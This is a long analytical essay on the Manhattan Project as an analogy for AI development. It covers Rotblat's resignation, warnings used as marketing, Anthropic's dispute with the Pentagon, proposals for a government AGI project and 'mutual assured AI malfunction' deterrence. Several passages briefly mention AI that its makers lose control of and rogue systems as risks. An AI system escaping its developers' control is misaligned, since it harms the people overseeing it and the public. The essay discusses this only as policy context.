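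Szilard is an awkward model. He helped write Einstein's 1939 letter warning Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, but in July 1945 he circulated a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan until Japan had seen and refused detailed terms of surrender. About 70 scientists signed, and the petition changed nothing. A reader might conclude that scientists should speak up sooner, or that they lose all influence over a weapon once the state owns it, which would be a reason to keep AI in private hands.

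### What AI researchers see in the book

Rhodes did not know about these readers until May 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, told him that the book was a "cult classic" in AI. People in the field had recommended it to Patel because its story reminded them of their own. Physicists noticed a chain reaction and worked out what it implied, much as AI researchers noticed that models improve predictably as they get bigger and extend the curve to something like human-level intelligence. Patel guessed that the researchers saw themselves as "at page 400" of the book.

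Rhodes replied that they must later talk about unintended consequences. When they returned to AI, he said it would be at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and that people had no idea what was coming. He also favoured laws to control it, since laws had worked to some extent for nuclear weapons. He knows the physicists' work in the 1940s well, but he was relying on his host for the state of AI, so his agreement adds little support to the comparison.

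A reader who thinks AI is at page 400 of Rhodes's book also expects it to succeed as the bomb did, but people rarely write or recommend 900-page histories of projects that failed. The physicists had a better reason for confidence, because they could calculate. Rhodes writes that two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, estimated in 1940 that a bomb would need about one pound of uranium-235. Their estimate was far below Rhodes's own figure of 125 pounds, but other physicists could check it, and even the correct amount was small enough for a country at war to produce. AI researchers have no comparable calculation of how much computing power human-level intelligence requires. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* makes a related criticism, that the bomb was a clear target from the moment physicists heard of fission, while the goals of AI are "extremely amorphous".

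Not every reader takes encouragement from the book. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) concludes that secrecy failed and that the physicist Niels Bohr was right to argue for openness. Patel mentioned one piece of evidence that secrecy failed: Soviet scientists guessed what the Americans were doing when the leading physicists stopped publishing.

### How the comparison works on a recruit

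Oppenheimer had to recruit scientists for Los Alamos, where the average age was 27, without telling them what they would build. Rhodes told Patel that Oppenheimer took young physicists for a walk, away from any microphones, and said that the work would certainly end the war and might end all war. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes benefits on the same scale, with most infectious diseases and cancers cured and human lives perhaps twice as long. The comparison with Los Alamos also makes routine work feel important. Patel compared a friend who specialised in making AI training processors run efficiently to the engineers who separated uranium isotopes, who were just as scarce.

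It can also make moral discomfort seem like a qualification for the job. Kevin Roose, a reporter for The New York Times, visited Anthropic for a July 2023 article and found that "dread was a dominant theme". In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, Roose compared himself to a food writer at a fashionable restaurant where the kitchen staff want to talk only about food poisoning. By the end of his visit, he found their anxiety reassuring. If it reassured a visiting journalist, it may well reassure an applicant who is uneasy about AI and wants colleagues who feel the same. But Ben Mann, one of the founders, told Roose that he was "not too concerned".

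But the Los Alamos physicists had misgivings too, and they built the bomb anyway. The theorist Victor Weisskopf later wrote that physics had once seemed almost "a spiritual quest" and that Los Alamos was its darkest part. Misgivings are evidence of seriousness when they change what someone does, as when a company delays a product against its commercial interest.

Another argument is that careful people must build powerful AI first. Fortune (2026) describes it as the theory that no rival will act as responsibly, so the company has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. Amodei gave Roose a version of it as a thought experiment, saying that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people who ignore such scruples would build it. Roose was not persuaded, because the argument assumes that Anthropic's motives will stay pure as competition grows. He found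 Amodei's other two reasons more persuasive. Researchers need advanced models to study their dangers, Amodei argued, and some discoveries make AI both more capable and safer, such as Anthropic's method of having one model check another against a written list of principles.

The history of the atomic bomb gives the argument that a careful company should build powerful AI first more support than it deserves. Frisch and Peierls wrote in 1940 that they could think of no shelter from an atomic bomb, and that the only protection was to have one too and threaten to use it. Such a threat can deter a government, but it can't deter an AI that its makers have lost control of or stop a careless company from having an accident. Finishing first therefore helps only if the careful company uses its lead, for example to test its AI for months or to have that AI defend people against other systems. Interconnects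 makes a similar point about the workers, observing that many people at Los Alamos believed they had to succeed or die, whereas many AI researchers push for success while believing it may hurt them.

Public evidence that Anthropic uses the bomb to recruit is thin. Its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, offers competitive pay and shares, matches employees' donations of up to a quarter of their share grant, and mentions that about half the technical staff arrived with no experience of machine learning. People can also be convinced of AI's importance before they join, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was, without a book about physicists to persuade them. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), in which he announced his move, looks back on his old team's research into AI's long-term effects, including the possibility of AI-enabled coups. Weinberg and Patel describe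 a shared reference among people who already work on AI, which may do more to keep them there than to bring them in.

### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, only one of the Los Alamos scientists left on moral grounds when their reason for building the bomb disappeared. This history is relevant to anyone who takes those scientists as a model.

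Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had left his wife and family in Poland and watched Germany invade. He went to Los Alamos in 1944 with his mentor, James Chadwick. Rotblat (1985) explained in *Leaving the bomb project* that he had needed to talk himself into the work. In the passage that Miller (2005) quotes, he says he convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to make sure that Germany never used one. He did not imagine using it even against the Germans.

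In March 1944 Rotblat had what he called "a disagreeable shock" when General Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat stayed until it became clear, towards the end of the year, that Germany had no bomb, and he left before Christmas. Rhodes told Patel that Rotblat left in May 1945, on hearing that Germany had been defeated, but Rotblat's own account is the better authority. The date matters because it shows that he left while Germany was still fighting, after the threat of a German bomb no longer justified his work.

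*Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash peace conferences, recounts that security officers showed Chadwick a thick dossier portraying Rotblat as a spy. Rotblat's belongings vanished on the train home. According to Digital Commonwealth, the authorities nearly prevented him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone. His colleagues therefore had no chance to follow his example or argue with it.

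According to CERN Courier, everyone at Los Alamos could see that Germany was losing the war, and it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, yet few questioned whether to continue. Many had begun to fear an arms race after the war. Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether the calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers.

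The scientists joined the Manhattan Project to beat Hitler to the bomb, but once there they found other, unrelated reasons for the work, such as saving soldiers from an invasion of Japan. Rhodes, who interviewed many of them decades later, said they had gone so far that they no longer thought in terms of regretting their work. They did regret how governments had handled it, and most had spent years trying to reduce the number of nuclear weapons. A recruit who plans to leave an AI company if its justification fails should expect to find new justifications too, and to have friends, a salary and an unfinished experiment as further reasons to stay.

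### An equivalent reason to leave an AI company

Rotblat could tell when to leave the Manhattan Project because his reason for joining depended on a fact that might change. The argument for working at a careful AI company also depends on facts.

| | Rotblat at Los Alamos | An employee of the "careful" AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for joining | Germany might build a bomb first. | A less careful company might build superhuman AI first. |
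| What would remove it | Germany has no bomb. | Rivals are far behind or equally careful, or the employer is no more careful than they are. |
| How one would know | Intelligence reports | Rivals' products, and the employer's own conduct |
| Cost of leaving | Suspicion of spying, and enforced silence | Lost pay, shares and colleagues |

The condition for founding OpenAI, that the expected gain in safety must exceed the harm from a faster race, also applies to staying at Anthropic. Suppose the company has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first, would be 10 percentage points safer than whoever wins otherwise, and does 2 points of harm by speeding up the race. The expected gain is 3 points, so the company does more good than harm. Now suppose commercial pressure halves its safety advantage to 5 points. The gain falls to 1.5 points and the company does net harm, even though its rivals are no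 less dangerous than before. The employee would find this out by watching her own employer, which is harder to do honestly than reading reports about Germany. Her job also matters, because someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour adds more to safety and speeds up the race less than someone who makes training faster.

The best-known departures from AI labs so far do not follow the pattern of Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project because a feared rival had turned out not to exist. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, after coming to think that general AI was closer than he had believed. The army had denied Rotblat that freedom. Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 amid disputes over the priority of safety, and announced a new company to build superintelligence a month later. Several researchers have since resigned with public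 warnings, including Jacob Coxon of Anthropic in September 2026.

Interconnects complains that people who worry about AI rarely name the measurements that would alarm them, and asks any laboratory that has chosen some to publish them. An employee could do something similar in private by writing down, on her first day, what she believes about rival laboratories, what she expects her employer to refuse to do, and what change would make her resign. Rotblat's colleagues made no such notes, as far as anyone knows.

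### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think this anguish serves a commercial purpose. A company that warns its product could end civilisation is also telling customers and investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel described a related habit and coined the word "criti-hype" for it. He meant criticism that feeds on a company's publicity and adds to it. A professor who warns that chatbots will soon control elections, without checking whether they change anyone's vote, has accepted the company's claim about its product and only disapproved of it. Vinsel was mostly writing about critics outside the industry, whereas Anthropic is accused of now producing both the publicity and the criticism itself.

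Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) offers a more elaborate theory in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype is short-lived because the product arrives and disappoints people. With "deep hype", promoters promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some vague later date, so nobody can check the claim now. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that uncertainty sustains this hype. People do not know what AGI is, what it will be for, when it will come or what it will be worth, or how it will affect government, the economy, relations between states and human survival. Stories about the future fill these gaps, and investors act on the stories. Promoters of a vague technology can always redefine it after a failure, whereas a narrow one such as insulin has little room to recover. In this account, the possibility of extinction lets investors present an extreme gamble as a moral duty.

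This explains well why a vague promise can survive disappointment. But the paper is theoretical and relies on statements by people who promote AGI, which can't show that investors invested because of them. It also assumes that AGI isn't technically feasible, which is the point in dispute. And it links AGI to a programme that treats regulation as obsolete, a description that fits some venture capitalists better than Amodei, who has supported transparency legislation.

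The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) applies the charge to Anthropic. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI, including rogue systems, weapons of mass destruction and dictatorship. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The magazine calls the essay a "pitch deck" because describing AI as "the most consequential technology in human history" excites investors as well as warning the public.

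The timing is weak evidence. If a company publishes one prominent warning every 30 days, a funding announcement on a random day has a 57 per cent chance of falling within 17 days after one. Investors also negotiate such deals over weeks or months. Anthropic's reported valuation was already about $350 billion around the time of the essay. Adding $30 billion of new money gives $380 billion, so the essay does not seem to have affected the price.

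The New Republic makes a stronger argument about Amodei's remedies. He proposes transparency laws, research into how models work, industry coordination and progressive taxation, and the magazine argues that someone who really expected danger within a year or two would ask for far more. But it also says that no company could stop even if it wanted to, because staff would defect and investors would sue. A sincere person in that position might also propose modest measures. *The Adolescence of Technology* warns readers to "avoid doomerism" and calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. Both a salesman and a sincere man who wanted people to act would want to strike this balance between alarm and hope.

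A warning about AI can make a product more or less attractive, depending on the danger it describes. Saying that a model could help someone design a weapon implies that the model is clever, but saying that nobody can reliably control it implies that it is defective, which should put off a bank choosing software for its accounts. If AI companies talked about danger for purely commercial reasons, one would expect many warnings of the first kind and few of the second. Amodei's essay contains both, since his list of risks includes rogue systems.

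Warnings can also bring regulation and make enemies, and Anthropic has made enemies. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, which clashed with Anthropic's restrictions on military use. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era* reports that officials then considered naming Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and gave the company until 5:01 pm on 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused the final offer. The dispute concerned weapons and surveillance, according to *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026). Trump called Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs" and announced that the government would phase out its products over six months.

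A company that cared only about sales would probably have signed. But the quarrel was about limits on use, not warnings, and Anthropic's restraint attracted many small customers even though it lost a very large one. By 2 March, Fortune was reporting that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store as users boycotted OpenAI over its own Pentagon contract. Officials had wanted Claude because it worked. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that defence leaders were alarmed to realise how indispensable it had become.

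The computer scientist Cal Newport is a harsh critic of Anthropic, but he doubts that its motive is money. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop building AI agents that work on their own for long periods and lose almost none of their projected revenue. He guesses that they continue because their leaders believe in salvation through technology. His claim about revenue is doubtful, since Claude Code, which carries out programming tasks by itself, was already earning billions. Still, a critic who thinks Anthropic's leaders are true believers cannot also claim that they don't mean what they say.

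An experiment could measure the effect that all these writers argue about. Researchers could show business customers the same product description with no warning, with a warning about misuse, or with a warning about loss of control, and ask what they would pay. If the customers warned about loss of control offered the most, that would be the first direct evidence for the marketing theory.

### Who should hold the bomb

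The technology writer M.G. Siegler notes that Amodei has compared AI with nuclear weapons when it suited his argument, including when he opposed the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. During the Pentagon dispute, his opponents used the comparison against him.

In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Erik Torenberg (2026) asks readers to imagine that they are President Truman in mid-1945, facing an invasion of Japan that may cause millions of casualties. Truman gets a call from Oppenheimer, who in this version runs the McBombalds Corporation, a private company that sells fast food and weapons and has two atomic bombs in stock. Truman wants to buy them, but Oppenheimer says that his board is not comfortable with using them on cities. He offers a demonstration over empty water, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near a population centre.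 McBombalds will keep its own bombs, which it can use without the switch, but Oppenheimer assures Truman that its executives can be trusted.

Torenberg accepts that the right answer is not obvious and that someone can reasonably wish nuclear weapons had never existed. But if AI is what Amodei believes it to be, he argues, Amodei may already hold such a weapon and be guided only by his own values. He says anyone who objects to the government having it must explain why a company deserves it more. Until someone does, he concludes, "America is all we have."

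This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the analogy to show how much is at stake but then treats AI as ordinary private property. The Manhattan Project had the government control that Torenberg wants, and no company kept the bomb for itself. But Torenberg's firm has a stake in who controls AI, because it invests in AI companies, including OpenAI. The firm is also an unlikely defender of state power. Belsunces Gonçalves cites a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, as a leading example of the view that democratic governments obstruct innovation.

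The thought experiment also leaves out several facts about the case. McBombalds is the only supplier, so Truman can't get the bomb if it refuses, whereas OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon almost immediately after Anthropic refused. McBombalds has a finished weapon with one terrible use, while Claude is a general tool that the military was already using, and Anthropic objected to particular uses of it. Companies often attach conditions when they sell to a government, which is free to buy elsewhere. Torenberg's objection would be much stronger against a company years ahead of its competitors, and the argument about getting there first implies that Anthropic should seek such a lead.

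Critics who distrust the Pentagon used the same history to make the opposite complaint. Forever Wars' *America Doesn’t Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To* (2026) describes Amodei's objections to the Pentagon as closer to hesitations and asks what he expected when he sold it advanced AI: "Bro, did you not see *Oppenheimer*?" On this view, his mistake was accepting the contract, because the physicists of 1945 had already learned that whoever commissions a weapon decides how to use it.

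Amodei does not appear to have answered Torenberg directly. During the dispute he said that Anthropic's people were "patriotic Americans" committed to defending the country, and that they would not give up their "red lines". He was defending two limits on today's products, which leaves open who should control an AI that really was as powerful as the bomb. If he thinks the state should eventually take charge, he could name the capability at which Anthropic would hand over its systems, and the limits on officials that he would want Congress to pass first.

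## Calls for a government Manhattan Project for AI

Torenberg argued in 2026 that if AI is as powerful as the bomb, the government should control it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had reached much the same conclusion in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, his essay on the coming of AGI. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

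Aschenbrenner expected the project to start as slowly as the original did. After Einstein's letter of 1939, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and they didn't act on a large scale until most of the scientists believed a bomb was close. He predicted that demonstrations of AI's dangers, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, would alarm officials in Washington around 2026 or 2027. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He said his main claim was a prediction, but he also called the project "the only sane" option.

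Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's original Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, and that OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. By June he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. An investor in chips and power would profit from the spending he predicted, but it is not clear that such an investor would profit if the state absorbed the leading laboratories.

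### The Commission's first recommendation

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay made the idea mainstream. The idea reached Congress five months after the essay. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created this commission in 2000 to examine how trade with China affects national security, so its job is to look for threats from China.

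In particular, the Commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating". Suppliers such as chip factories would have to fill orders with this rating, the highest in the government's priority system, before all others.

All 12 commissioners approved the report, but it contained 32 recommendations, so the vote does not show how strongly each supported this one. The Commission's definition of AGI suggests that nobody examined the proposal very closely. It describes systems that are "as good as or better than" people in every area of thought and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equalled people would meet only the first half of this definition, so Congress could not have known when the programme had succeeded.

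One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive, according to a Reuters passage in the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*. Palantir sells software to the American military and could have expected to gain from a large AI programme. Helberg argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. He also told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the Commission's 793-page report contains no evidence of a Chinese AGI programme.

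The Commission can only advise Congress. Martina and Tong (2024) reported in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the Commission gave no specific investment strategies. Congress did not set up the programme over the following year, and people in the executive branch were the next to use the analogy.

### The Energy Department and the Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy descends directly from the Manhattan Project, by way of the Atomic Energy Commission and a short-lived research agency, as Poneman (2024) recounts in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*. He thinks that the analogy between AI and atomic fission "breaks down rather quickly", but that the institutions the project left behind could still help with AI.

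On 28 February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the wartime project enriched uranium, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2" (WPLN, *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*). He announced that his department would promote nuclear energy at the site, mainly to power AI. He also helped launch a session at which more than 1,000 government scientists and OpenAI employees worked together. Greg Brockman, who had foreseen a "Government project" in his 2017 plan for OpenAI, took part. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*, Wright promised that the United States would win the AI race, "but first, we must unleash our energy dominance". He thus used the analogy to argue for an energy policy he would have favoured without AI.

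Wright took the message from speeches to social media, where he posted that "The AI race is the second Manhattan project", as The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported. The Department of Energy issued a similar call. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* responded that the original was a warning about what happens when the state conscripts science. The department has since announced plans for private developers to build AI data centres and power plants on its land, according to its *What is Super Intelligence?*. This would give the department a central place in AI policy.

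The Genesis Mission order of 24 November 2025 strengthened the Manhattan Project comparison's place in federal policy. Scientific American summarized the order's comparison slightly inexactly. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the text in the Federal Register, compares the "historic national effort" that the country's challenges require to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". The order makes no claim about scale, which officials added when they described it to the press.

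The order does not mention AGI either. It directs the energy secretary to build a platform that combines federal supercomputers with the government's scientific data. Researchers will use it to train AI models for science and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 problems, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) states the aim as doubling the productivity of American research, which is a different goal from the one the Commission had proposed.

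The order gave Wright authority at once but set no budget. Its main tasks depended on whatever Congress appropriated, and it came during deep cuts to federal research grants. The administration announced its $5 billion in commitments eight months later. Companies quickly associated themselves with the mission. NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* calls it "NVIDIA’s AI-for-science initiative", built on the chipmaker's long collaboration with the department.

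### "Super Intelligence" in 2026

In 2026 the White House began to use a grander term for AI and a milder comparison than the atomic bomb. On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In the announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump did not mention the bomb but wrote that many people consider the technology "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet".

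The change of comparison suits his policy. Private firms led the Industrial Revolution and built most of the internet, so comparing AI to either implies that companies should stay in charge, whereas the Manhattan Project comparison implies state ownership. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the Force will not function as a research laboratory and has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role. It will consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others.

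Clayton kept the part of the nuclear analogy about the race. "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks," he said, especially from adversaries. Nobody can check a claim about unidentified risks, and he did not say what the country would have to be first to build. Commentators also still use the older comparison. *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (Malmgren, 2026) appeared four weeks before the renaming order.

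The new term makes official claims harder to judge. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that the order also tells the administration to draft a definition of "Super Intelligence", so the government adopted the name before deciding what it meant. The Energy Department defines it on its web page as a broad area that includes machines able to "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which would cover an email spam filter. The page looks like an older one about AI with the term replaced, because the old abbreviation survives in places. For example, the heading "AI testbeds" appears above a sentence about "SI testbeds".

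The White House's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is "in a race for Super Intelligence" and lists the Genesis Mission as its flagship programme for science. By the Energy Department's definition, America has had superintelligence for decades, and Genesis never set out to build superintelligence in the usual sense. The website could easily lead readers to conclude that the AGI project Aschenbrenner predicted has begun, although the order establishing Genesis has not changed.

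### Six points of comparison

Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI were already common in August 2019, when the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina tested the analogy in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They found five differences and one similarity.

| Point | The Manhattan Project | AI as they saw it in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Science | About 50 years of atomic and nuclear physics came first. | Nobody understood the principles of intelligence. |
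| Goal | The engineering problem was clear, and the Trinity test proved success. | Researchers had no agreed test for AGI. |
| Experts | Refugee and American physicists worked on one military goal. | Experts worked for businesses with different aims. |
| Money | A single project received $2 billion. | No government project came close. |
| Threat | The scientists feared a Nazi bomb. | No concern about AI was as urgent. |
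| Control (the likeness) | The scientists could not decide how the government used the bomb. | AI researchers would probably have as little say. |

The history behind the first point is sound. According to Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, physicists had worked out the essential theory by about the summer of 1942, and the main remaining obstacle was separating uranium isotopes. Martin and Halina concluded that a crash programme is much riskier when the principles are unknown. The United States had already tried such a programme in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear of Japan. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, calls it a universally acknowledged failure.

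Events since 2019 have weakened this first objection but not removed it. Martin and Halina thought writing cake recipes and playing chess were tasks for separate programs, but a single chatbot now writes recipes and software and translates text. Companies achieved this mostly with larger models and more data, and they still have no theory of intelligence. AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the same researchers might answer differently today.

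The second objection is stronger than it was in 2019, because the Commission proposed a national programme with a definition that contradicts itself and the White House has announced a race towards something it has not yet defined.

The third also still holds. Aschenbrenner's merger has not happened, and the leading companies continue to compete. A session with 1,000 scientists is very different from Los Alamos, where the army could control the researchers' movements and mail. Martin and Halina remarked that many people who ask for a Manhattan Project would be horrified if the government took experts from their jobs and shut them in a remote laboratory.

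The fourth objection is the most out of date. Martin and Halina thought the whole world might take several decades to invest as much in AI as the United States had in the bomb. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the Manhattan Project at its peak took 0.4 per cent of the American economy, which would now be about $100 billion a year. That is roughly the yearly investment promised to Stargate, a single private data-centre venture involving OpenAI. The objection still applies to governments. Even if the administration spent its whole $5 billion for Genesis in one year, that would be a twentieth of the $100 billion.

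Officials now speak as if they faced a threat from a rival, but the public evidence for one is thin. The rival may prove to be as far behind as Germany was with the atomic bomb.

The likeness between AI labs and the Manhattan Project became clearer when Anthropic insisted on limits to military use and the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. Unlike the project's physicists, however, Anthropic owned its technology and could refuse to sell it.

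### Electricity or a bomb

Martin and Halina preferred to compare AI to the electrical grid. Private companies built the grid piece by piece, people disagreed about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The forum post *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* uses the example of electricity to answer Aschenbrenner. It finds his technical forecasts believable but denies that a state takeover follows from them, because no government ran a secret programme to develop electricity even though armies could not fight without it.

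The reason, on this view, is that a bomb is a finished weapon, while electricity is an input to thousands of products. If AGI is "intelligence on tap", a government can keep its military uses secret without controlling the companies that supply it, as it does with most military technology. But if a copy of one AI model is enough to give an enemy decisive power, the government has to guard the model itself. Evidence about how much extra equipment, data and expertise an army needs to make a stolen model useful would help decide between the two comparisons.

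### Why a crash programme might provoke an attack

The best-known strategic objection comes from people who take the bomb comparison seriously. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), argues that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence could not be kept secret, because rivals could see its enormous data centres from space. It predicts that China would race the United States or sabotage the programme, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres, rather than wait for the United States to gain permanent dominance or lose control of its creation.

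They called the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They advised the government to rely on this deterrent, keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and compete in ordinary ways such as making its own chips. Wang's company did business with the Pentagon and might well have profited from a crash programme, which makes his opposition somewhat more credible.

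The logic is easy to write down. Let *L* be the harm that China's leaders expect from American dominance, *s* the amount by which sabotage would reduce its probability, and *R* the cost of the retaliation they expect. Sabotage makes sense to them if

*s* × *L* > *R*.

Suppose sabotage would lower the probability of dominance by 20 percentage points. If the leaders think dominance would be twice as bad as retaliation, the expected benefit of sabotage is 0.4 times the harm from retaliation, and they should hold back. If they think dominance would be ten times as bad, the expected benefit is twice the harm, which favors sabotage. An advocate who tells Congress that whoever wins will rule the world is also telling Beijing that *L*, the harm from dominance, is enormous. The Manhattan Project avoided this problem because Germany and Japan did not know how far it had progressed and could not easily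 have bombed its plants in Tennessee.

However, the formula does not specify who owns the data centres. A private company about to build superintelligence would give China the same motive, and its data centres would be just as visible. Stealing a model may also be cheaper and less dangerous than destroying it. The objection is therefore stronger against the Commission's word "racing" than against state control, because announcing a race can persuade a hesitant rival to start racing.

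### The best case for a state programme

People who want a state programme can reply that a private race is already under way and that the government could make it safer. Their first argument is that the government could help prevent theft. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the valuable product of AI research, and anyone who copies them can run the model. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report by the research organisation RAND found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. The public can't verify that claim, but the RAND finding is enough to support the argument.

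The second is about time. Suppose three American companies are within a month of one another and all are six months ahead of China. None of them can delay for more than a month to test a worrying model without losing its place. A merged project could spend nearly all six months on safety. But if China has stolen the weights, there is no lead and so no time for safety work, which is why Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies government involvement.

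Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive should command the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal. Governments have courts, legislatures and officers who may refuse illegal orders, whereas the special arrangements meant to let AI companies govern themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". He adds that only governments can make treaties, and he wants the United States to offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they give up building their own, much as the nuclear powers offered civilian reactors.

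The case for a government project is serious, and it answers several objections to private development that the companies have not. But it depends on the government being competent and accountable, and the original Manhattan Project is a poor model for that. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice-president did not know about it, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's leaders. He admits that he is not confident a government project would handle the dangers well. A single project would also leave nobody outside it with the knowledge to notice its mistakes.

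The government could act on the strongest part of the argument, without a race or a merger, by helping companies guard their model weights and requiring all of them to observe the same pauses. So far, the federal programmes that use the Manhattan Project's name do little of what Aschenbrenner proposes. The Genesis order requires security for the government's own platform, but it does not protect the companies' most advanced models, put anyone in charge of them or slow their development.

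### When one technology outweighs every objection

Aschenbrenner wrote that almost all other politics about AI laboratories and AI governance is "a sideshow" compared with making the government project competent. AI Now objects to sidelining other issues in this way. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other goal. Its example is Schmidt, who dismissed worries about data centre emissions, arguing that people will not cooperate well enough to solve climate change, so AGI is the best hope. AI Now complains that earlier promoters of technology at least had to show how their product would solve a problem. It adds that warnings of extinction have the same effect as promises of abundance, because both make AI seem all-powerful and strengthen the idea of an arms race.

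The political scientist Jon Lindsay makes the religious version of this complaint in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), published on the day Trump signed the Genesis order. He compares talk about AGI to eschatology, the teaching about the end of the world. Christian writers use the Greek word *katechon* for whatever holds back the end times, and Lindsay sees the worldwide moratorium that Yudkowsky demands as a *katechon* against AGI. In Lindsay's account, the investor Peter Thiel instead warns that fear of AI will lead to a global tyranny of regulators, a kind of Antichrist, which military competition can hold back. In both stories, fear of a final catastrophe justifies an extreme policy, as fear of Hitler's bomb did in the 1940s.

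Lindsay's "scatology" is a joking reference to bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech meant to persuade by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Lindsay thinks that AI firms and defence contractors have strong incentives to produce it, since visions of both paradise and apocalypse help sell their products. He also says that Henry Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie contradict themselves in their book by predicting that AI will bring both order and chaos. In logic a contradiction implies every statement, so he concludes that stories about AGI can justify anything.

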